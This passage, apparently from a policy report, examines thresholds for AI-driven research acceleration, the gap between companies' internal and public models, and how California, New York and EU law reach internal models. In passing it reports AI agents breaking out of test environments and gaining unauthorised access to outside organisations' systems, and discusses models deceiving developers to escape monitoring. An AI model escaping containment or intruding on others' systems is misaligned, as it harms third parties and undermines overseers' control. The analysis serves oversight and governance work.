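Some proposals apply the limit to a company's overall rate of progress instead of to individual models. If research speeds up by a set factor, the company has to stop or add safeguards.

Forethought's rough research note of March 2025 sets the danger level at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress includes better algorithms, data, prompts and tools, but not more chips. A company that used to take 12 months to halve the computing power needed to train a given model would now take four months, so after a year it would need only an eighth as much.

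Because tripling would be so dangerous, the company should pause earlier, when either of these things happens:

- It has made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, and AI is plausibly the reason. If AI is very likely the reason, one year's worth in six months is enough.
- AI can do many AI research tasks on its own, so that a threefold speed-up might soon be possible.

The pause would last until the company's security could withstand both a well-resourced government and the company's own best models, and its alignment and monitoring were good enough to keep a misaligned model from corrupting its successors. A responsible outside organisation would also have to approve any decision to advance capabilities rapidly.

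### Anthropic's threshold

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

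Doubling the rate of progress squares the annual growth in effective compute. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, the company would make two years' progress in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. The company could therefore increase effective compute 60-fold in a year without reaching the threshold, so the policy can't serve as a tight cap on annual growth.

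The threshold is measured against past progress, not against what the company could do today without AI. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive, but new ideas have become twice as hard to find. Progress continues at its old rate, and the threshold isn't met. Anthropic made this explicit in July, reasoning that in such a case the trend might simply continue. The rate of progress is the right thing to measure for someone who wants to limit the size of each year's step. But a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without meeting the threshold.

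Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. The company promises to pursue ambitious security projects, keep complete logs of its important AI development work and have AI search them for problems, and systematically check its models' alignment. It also promises to publish its findings, with an outside review. Under the policy's stricter first version, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

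The current policy still includes two narrower promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though the promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to go fast is greatest.

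According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, gives the company's uncertain view that this model doesn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling. The 14-day wait, which the policy's threshold had not required, came twenty days later.

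### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the next level, Critical, if it is either a superhuman research-scientist agent or makes generational improvements, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". That pace would mean a new generation about every four weeks.

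At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This commitment is stronger than Anthropic's, though the halt has no minimum length and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

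The framework dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its next frontier model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it slowed and partly paused training while it improved its safeguards. How OpenAI would apply the self-improvement threshold is less clear.

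*OpenAI's red line*, as a critic called it in May 2026, comes too late. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* takes "several months" to mean six. At five times the 2024 pace, a company would make two and a half years' progress in that time, which the essay rounds up to about three. The same calculation works for Forethought's triggers:

| Trigger | Time at the faster pace | Progress in that time, at the old pace |
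|---|---|---|
| Forethought, AI plausibly the cause | 18 months at 2× | 3 years |
| Forethought, AI very likely the cause | 6 months at 2× | 1 year |
| OpenAI, if "several" means three | 3 months at 5× | 1 year 3 months |
| OpenAI, if "several" means six | 6 months at 5× | 2 years 6 months |

Forethought counts only software progress and OpenAI counts whole generations of models, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. The table also leaves out the time before research reached the faster pace. Still, a company following Forethought's slower trigger could make as much progress before it paused as one following OpenAI's. But the company following OpenAI's trigger would by then be advancing five times as fast as before, so any delay in stopping would allow much more further progress.

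### Measuring a speed-up before it happens

A trigger based on past progress can't fire until some of that progress has happened. Forethought proposes that companies measure their software progress every two months. Because a short period of fast progress may be luck, Forethought also wants a long record of it, unless AI is clearly the cause. A sudden acceleration could take a company past the danger level before the record was long enough.

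Companies can measure employees' productivity sooner, through surveys or by giving a new model to only some of them, but productivity gains may not speed up research equally. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that two months later the company did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI. A trigger based on code output would have gone off long before one based on research speed.

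The alternative is to forecast, which leaves more to judgement. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that that month's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

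METR disagreed with Anthropic again over the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's own determination came almost four months after that date. At twice the normal pace, four months is enough for eight months' progress. The threshold itself leaves room for disagreement, and METR had access to a great deal of private data, so the dispute isn't only due to outsiders knowing less.

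*OpenAI's red line* suggests replacing judgements like these with a number that outsiders can check. The number is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. Development would halt when the horizon reached two months, roughly the time the essay thinks a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. An independent body would measure the horizon. When the essay appeared, the GPT-5.5 system card named an outside evaluator for every risk OpenAI tracked except self-improvement.

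This trigger could fire before research sped up, because it measures what a model can do rather than what the company has done with it. It could also fire too early, if long tasks turned out to be a poor guide to research. The critic admits that two months is somewhat arbitrary and cares more about having a fixed commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains why that might matter. He expects a company to change its threshold or find another way to ignore it if a model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to act if a model was obviously dangerous but technically below it. Anthropic revised the definition of its threshold in April and again in July 2026, and it plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

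## How far internal models run ahead and how much they speed up research

People who disagree about where to apply an increment limit often disagree first about how far a company's internal models run ahead of its public ones and how much they speed up research. If the lead stays at a few weeks, a limit on public release also restricts most of what the company can do in private. But if internal models speed up research and the lead keeps growing, the same limit may soon cover only models that the company's own staff have stopped using.

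### Release dates in 2026

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies usually use their best models internally for weeks or months of testing and revision before a possible release. The known dates for 2026 fit this pattern, though most are incomplete.

| Model | Internal use | Limited release | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
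| Claude Mythos Preview | from 24 February | 7 April | none |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | before 9 June | 9 June (Mythos 5) | 9 June (Fable 5) |
| GPT-5.6 | before 26 June | 26 June | cleared by 8 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | in training by 20 July | early September, for its strongest hacking abilities | early September |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | heavy by 14 August | none planned | none planned |

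Only Mythos Preview has an exact starting date. Anthropic announced it six weeks later, and the public got Fable 5 nine weeks after that.

Astra's lead is harder to work out. OpenAI was running reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release in August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that a broad release was coming soon, with the strongest hacking abilities reserved at first for trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). The rollout began within days, six or seven weeks after 20 July. However, training was already under way on that date, and staff may have begun using the model for real work earlier or later.

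How much capability a lead in weeks represents depends on how fast the company is progressing. At a company's old pace, fifteen weeks produces about three and a half months of progress. If the pace has doubled, the same fifteen weeks produces about seven months of progress at the old pace.

The gap between internal and public models also widens and narrows. On 8 June the public had nothing at the level of Mythos Preview, but a day later it had Fable 5. A regulator who measured it once a year could find a large gap or almost none, depending on the date. The useful measurement for a gap limit is the one taken just before a public release, when the gap is widest.

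Anthropic may never release Model 2. In the risk report it published on 14 August, the company wrote that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company said Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains but doesn't intend to release. So Anthropic didn't present Model 2 as a finished product that it was holding back. A release limit would not cover the model, even if the company neither hid it nor postponed its release.

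Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. That suggests a modest gap in August. But Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

### The Axios report of November 2026

By November, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were describing a much larger gap. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed it would be safe to release them.

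The account comes from more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They described the gap without test scores or dates, and employees worried about safety may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But in the replies Mills quotes, the companies don't dispute that the models exist. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

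Some of what unreleased models can do is publicly known. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Mills also says unreleased models were behind the summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment.

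Measuring the gap from these results would require giving a public model the same problems and the same computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as outsiders do. Part of the apparent lead may therefore come from more computing power rather than a better model.

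If the employees are right about the danger, a company can't safely meet a gap limit by releasing models sooner. It would have to hold its internal models back until the public ones caught up, which amounts to a limit on training or internal use. A release limit would do even less, because it wouldn't cover models that are never released. According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

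### OpenAI's measurements

Whether the lead compounds depends on how much the internal models contribute to research. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on that contribution.

OpenAI added up the time its agents spent running and divided it into eight-hour workdays. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

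The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These are the prices a customer would pay, so the cost to OpenAI is probably lower. Usage was also rising quickly. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, uses the same prices to calculate the doubling rate in its title.

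The number of experiments per active experimenter was also higher in August than in any other month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. By November, when OpenAI published an update, agents could finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They did well at checking training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks that involved inference.

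These figures partly support both sides. Agents already do much of the work that a limit on internal use would restrict, so such a limit would have a real effect. But if people have to step in on most of the longer tasks, research still moves at roughly human speed, and a release-only limit looks less dangerous.

### Why activity is not progress

The 3.1 figure measures how long AI agents run. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it doesn't count discoveries, successful experiments or better models. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds a full workday, and two agents that each spend eight hours solving the same problem add two. Popular AI's article corrects Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), which described the figure as more than three days of research output for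 every human day.

Usage can also grow faster than research can. Anything that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its usage figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and slow the rest of the work.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them for writing code and half for choosing ideas and waiting for experiments. If agents make the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 50 + 50/8, or about 56 days:

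speed-up = 100 / 56.25 ≈ 1.8

If the coding took no time at all, the project would still take 50 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.

Thomas Kwa of METR used a model of this kind to ask what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output implies about its research. If the other half of the work were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most double, because researchers would run out of ideas that were ready to code. An eightfold rise means that the bottleneck is less strict, or that easier coding leads people to write code that wasn't worth writing before. In the second case, a team tests many more ideas but finds only a few more good ones. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

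More experiments don't necessarily mean faster progress either. OpenAI's computing power grew significantly over the same period, and researchers with more chips would probably have run more experiments even without agents.

Surveying researchers does not easily resolve these questions. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report, but METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

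OpenAI's November update moved closer to measuring progress by including a measure of the models that the research produces. Besides lines of code and experiments, OpenAI reported its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best available estimate of a speed-up uses the same approach. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. They then compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About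 Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results:

| Estimate | Pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first would weaken the finding considerably.

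*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't account for the acceleration. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. By this rough calculation, keeping AI out of Anthropic's research entirely would cut its current pace by 40 per cent. This is the best evidence so far for limiting internal use.

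Data on internal models are also evidence against watching only public models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single jump while progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the internal models rules out that explanation and, together with other recent additions, raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A regulator who tested models only at release could have missed the change or noticed it late.

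The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, whereas AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before.

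Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, but readers couldn't have known this from its public August report, which put the speed-up below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between the two versions could determine whether a limit that takes effect at exactly 2 applies.

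Even a true doubling of Anthropic's pace wouldn't prove that its lead over the public keeps growing. If Anthropic stayed at twice its old pace and always released models fifteen weeks after first using them, the public would remain behind by about seven months of progress at the old pace. The gap widens year after year only if the pace keeps rising, as it does in the calculation in the case for a gap limit. METR's main comparison covers one period before the change and one after it, which isn't enough to distinguish a one-time jump from continuing acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

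### Google's two accounts

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for that model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. AI was automating some parts of the work, and people remained involved.

If every company were in this position, a release limit would leave little out, because internal models wouldn't be pulling away.

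By contrast, in an interview published six weeks later, on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He also credited it with the faster launch schedule. Citing the interview, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November.

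Both accounts can be accurate. AI may do a large share of the work while progress continues at its old rate, if new ideas are getting harder to find or people spend the saved time elsewhere. The four versions released in five weeks also offered different trade-offs between speed and depth. They weren't four generations, so their release in that time needn't mean that capability rose faster.

Incentives could explain some of the difference too. A company that reports acceleration in a safety document invites demands for stronger safeguards, while a chief executive talking to a newspaper has reasons to make progress sound impressive. The October report was written for only one of the four versions, Argon, and the lab's research may have sped up by the time of the interview.

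### Trends in public models

Progress in public models has also sped up, for a reason that may have little to do with AI research automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results only, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date, and checked how well each curve predicted later results.

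To put models on one scale, the mathematics index uses this formula:

chance of solving a question = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a point better succeeds 73 per cent of the time. The scale needs questions that the best models still sometimes fail. When they solve everything, the index can no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic had a similar problem with its tests of Model 2.

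Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools. However, it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

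Fitting two straight lines to the data suggests that the pace changed once. Curves that bend steadily upwards fitted nearly as well, so the analysis can't rule out compounding. But Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and used more reinforcement learning and inference. This favours a training limit that counts reinforcement learning. A ban on using AI for research would not have stopped people from inventing the method behind reasoning models.

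Reasoning models probably don't explain METR's result, because METR's earlier period already included about a year of them. Both analyses share the weakness of relying heavily on tasks where software can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Choosing a research direction isn't that kind of task.

Direct tests of research ability are still new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of no, based on an Epoch AI test called InnovationEval. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, also found that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The findings are compatible because a model can improve quickly and still be unable to do all the work of AI R&D.

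### How fast research could go on the same chips

Even under a cap on computing power, AI could still speed up research using the chips a company already has. Observers disagree about how far that could go. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some who expect full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who see the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. IFP, a US think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but thinks it is much less clear how much that automation would speed up research.

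Experiments may limit how much AI can speed up research. If 40 per cent of a project's time goes on experiments that can't run faster on the same chips, unlimited AI labour could make research at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. If the share is 10 per cent, the maximum is 10 times. Both maximums could rise if AI designed better experiments that needed fewer chips.

The other possibility is that AI researchers can largely replace experiments. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Putting AI researchers in place of experimental computing in the equation from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives:

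percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency ∝ A^(λ − β)

As before, A is the level of the algorithms, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller.

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the tenth takes about three and a half months when λ − β = 0.2 and about three and a half years when λ − β = −0.2. A small error in λ or β could turn a forecast of runaway progress into one of stagnation, and both are hard to measure. Real research probably lies between the two cases, with a loop that speeds up until experiments hold it back.

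Whether experiments set the pace of research affects what a limit should cover. If they do, a government could control most of the acceleration by limiting chips and training runs, without inspecting what employees do with their models. If AI researchers can replace experiments, the government would also need to limit internal use.

Forecasts have not been very reliable so far. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's extrapolation is about who does the work, so even if it is right, progress could speed up by a little or a lot.

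### Measurements that would settle the question

To measure the gap, an independent evaluator could run the same unpublished tests on each company's best internal model and its best public one every three months. The evaluator would give both models the same tools and computing power, then retest the internal model with everything the company normally gives it. Comparing the two models would show how much better the internal one is, and comparing the internal model's two results would show how much the company gains from its chips and software.

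Measuring the compounding would take an experiment inside a company. Suppose Anthropic randomly divided its research teams into two groups with equal numbers of chips. For three months, one group would use the newest internal model and the other the best public one, including for coding. An evaluator would then measure how much less computing power each group's methods needed to train a small model to a fixed score. If the first group improved efficiency by 20 per cent and the second by 10 per cent, research would have gone about 1.9 times as fast with the newer model.

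A company would dislike running an experiment that gives half its researchers a worse tool, and the two groups would have to avoid sharing discoveries. Anthropic's 14-day wait creates a small version of this experiment whenever the company finishes a frontier model, but two weeks is too short for most research to show results.

Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with each generation of models. If the advantage stayed around 1.9, the public would fall behind by a roughly constant amount, and a limit on release or on the gap might be enough. If it rose to 3 and then to 5, the lead would be compounding, and only a limit on training or internal use could slow it.

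## What existing and proposed law requires of internal models

To measure or limit a company's internal models, a government needs legal power over systems that nobody outside the company can use. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover such models to some extent, and several US federal proposals would too. None of the laws or proposals in the table below contains an increment limit, and those that would let a government block a model generally allow it only at release.

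| Law or proposal | What triggers a duty | Main duty | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Very large training runs, extensive internal use, release | Follow a published safety framework and report on internal risks | Nothing, but fines of up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same, plus developing or operating a model in the state | The same, plus registration | Work by unregistered companies, in theory |
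| EU AI Act | Release, and internal use on a disputed reading | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Sales in Europe |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | Development for use in commerce, release | Give the government code, data and weights on request | Release |
| Senate draft | Product design, release | Design products to prevent catastrophes | Release |
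| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluations | Accept independent evaluators | Release, by court order |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's framework | Use of AI to develop new models | Disclose that use | Nothing |

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 applies to a developer once it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The main duties on internal models apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates. A well-funded laboratory that used its models only internally might have too little revenue for those duties to apply.

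*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), available in AGORA, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, but doesn't count giving it to an outside tester. By this definition, Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, when its partners got access, and had to publish a report on the model's risks by that date. It had already used the model internally for six weeks. Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release, would never need such a report.

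A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risk that an internal model evades human oversight. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

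The public can't read these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish risk assessments for internal models, but amendments made them confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI reported that its heavier users each use more than $7,000 of AI a day, and at that rate one researcher could use $1 million of AI in about 140 days.

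SB 53 does not let the state stop a training run or take a model out of internal use. But the attorney general can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives voluntary limits some legal force. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, it could face a fine for ignoring the wait. It could also remove the wait from the framework first. The law allows 30 days to publish and explain such a change, so the public might not learn of it until after the 14 days were over.

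The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke that behaviour. If an internal agent broke into another company's computers and did modest damage, the incident might therefore not count unless the agent had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

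New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million. Companies will need the state's agreement to report on internal risks less often than every three months.

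The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has a clause that prohibits large developers from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and people the state can contact, but it doesn't have to mention any model. Once a company has filed the statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs, the clause doesn't restrict which models it trains. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

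New York's regulator can add reporting requirements without a new law. It could probably require companies to report the gap between their internal and public models, which would help a government that later wanted to limit the gap. Nothing in the text lets the regulator set a cap or a waiting period.

Supporters of the California law see it as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls the law a critical first step and reports that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report concludes that California still needs to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

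### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The EU's AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), the summary of a longer legal memorandum, calls its coverage an open question but argues that the Act probably applies. It finds support for this in four situations:

- A company makes an internal AI system available for its own use in the EU.
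- A company supplies a system for business use on the EU market, and the business is its own.
- A developer based in the EU, or a foreign developer's staff there, use an internal system.
- People in the EU, such as a foreign company's staff, use the output of a system that runs elsewhere.

All four depend on some link with Europe. An American company might avoid the Act by keeping an internal model and its output away from European staff, though this would somewhat hinder its research.

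The main argument against coverage depends on the difference between a model and a system. A system is a model together with the software that makes it usable. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service, including for its own use. For general-purpose models, the same article mentions only placing them on the market. A developer could therefore argue that a model it never sells is outside the Act.

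Apollo Research doesn't find this argument persuasive. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Engineers can do little with bare weights, so nearly all real internal use involves a system. This is a good answer in practice, but a developer could still challenge it in court, because recitals only help courts interpret EU laws and can't create duties by themselves.

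Article 2(6), one of the Act's two research exemptions, covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research reads this narrowly, so that a small model that researchers train to study deception would qualify but a model that helps a company build its next product would not, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction and describes scientific research as work under controlled conditions at laboratory scale.

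On this reading, the exemption wouldn't cover Anthropic's Model 2 if staff used it in the EU, because their work with it presumably helped with products. The European Commission could still read the exemption more broadly. Apollo Research notes that the Commission might count very large AI research projects as science, by analogy with the particle accelerator at CERN.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. This probably leaves most training outside the Act, though exactly which activities qualify is unsettled. If internal use counts as putting a model into service, as Apollo Research reads the Act, a company can't rely on the exemption once employees use the model for real work. The Act would then cover internal use much better than it covers training.

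Even where the Act applies, the Commission would learn little about a model that stays inside the company. The Code of Practice, which Kwon and Casper examined, sets out how developers that sign it can comply with the Act. It requires detailed reports on a model's abilities and risks only when a company places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

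### The Commission's inquiries

Incidents during testing have given the Commission a chance to find out how much the Act covers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in the summer of 2026 an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google later reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

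The EU's AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntarily published documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports this, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. As of 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

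*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The dispute is probably over Article 2(8), which exempts testing before release, because the agents were being tested when they broke out. The companies can argue that the exemption covers these tests. But it excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real companies' computers. The Commission could rely on that exclusion, though the companies could reply that they never planned a real-world test.

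A decision against the companies would suggest that the Commission can act on some unreleased models before anyone uses them for real work. A decision in their favour would be less informative, since it might exempt tests without exempting internal use. Neither decision would give the Commission an increment limit. Its power to restrict a model's sale in Europe also does little about a model a company never meant to sell.

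### How a constantly changing model escapes oversight

Kwon and Casper studied SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in January 2026. They found three gaps in how these laws and bills treat internal models: unclear scope, checks made at only one point in time, and regulators' lack of information.

Suppose a company starts testing a coding model on 1 January and trains it further every night on its engineers' work. Each update makes the model 0.5 per cent more capable on some agreed measure. A few researchers try it in January. By the end of March the whole company depends on it and it can start training runs on its own, but nobody outside the company has used it.

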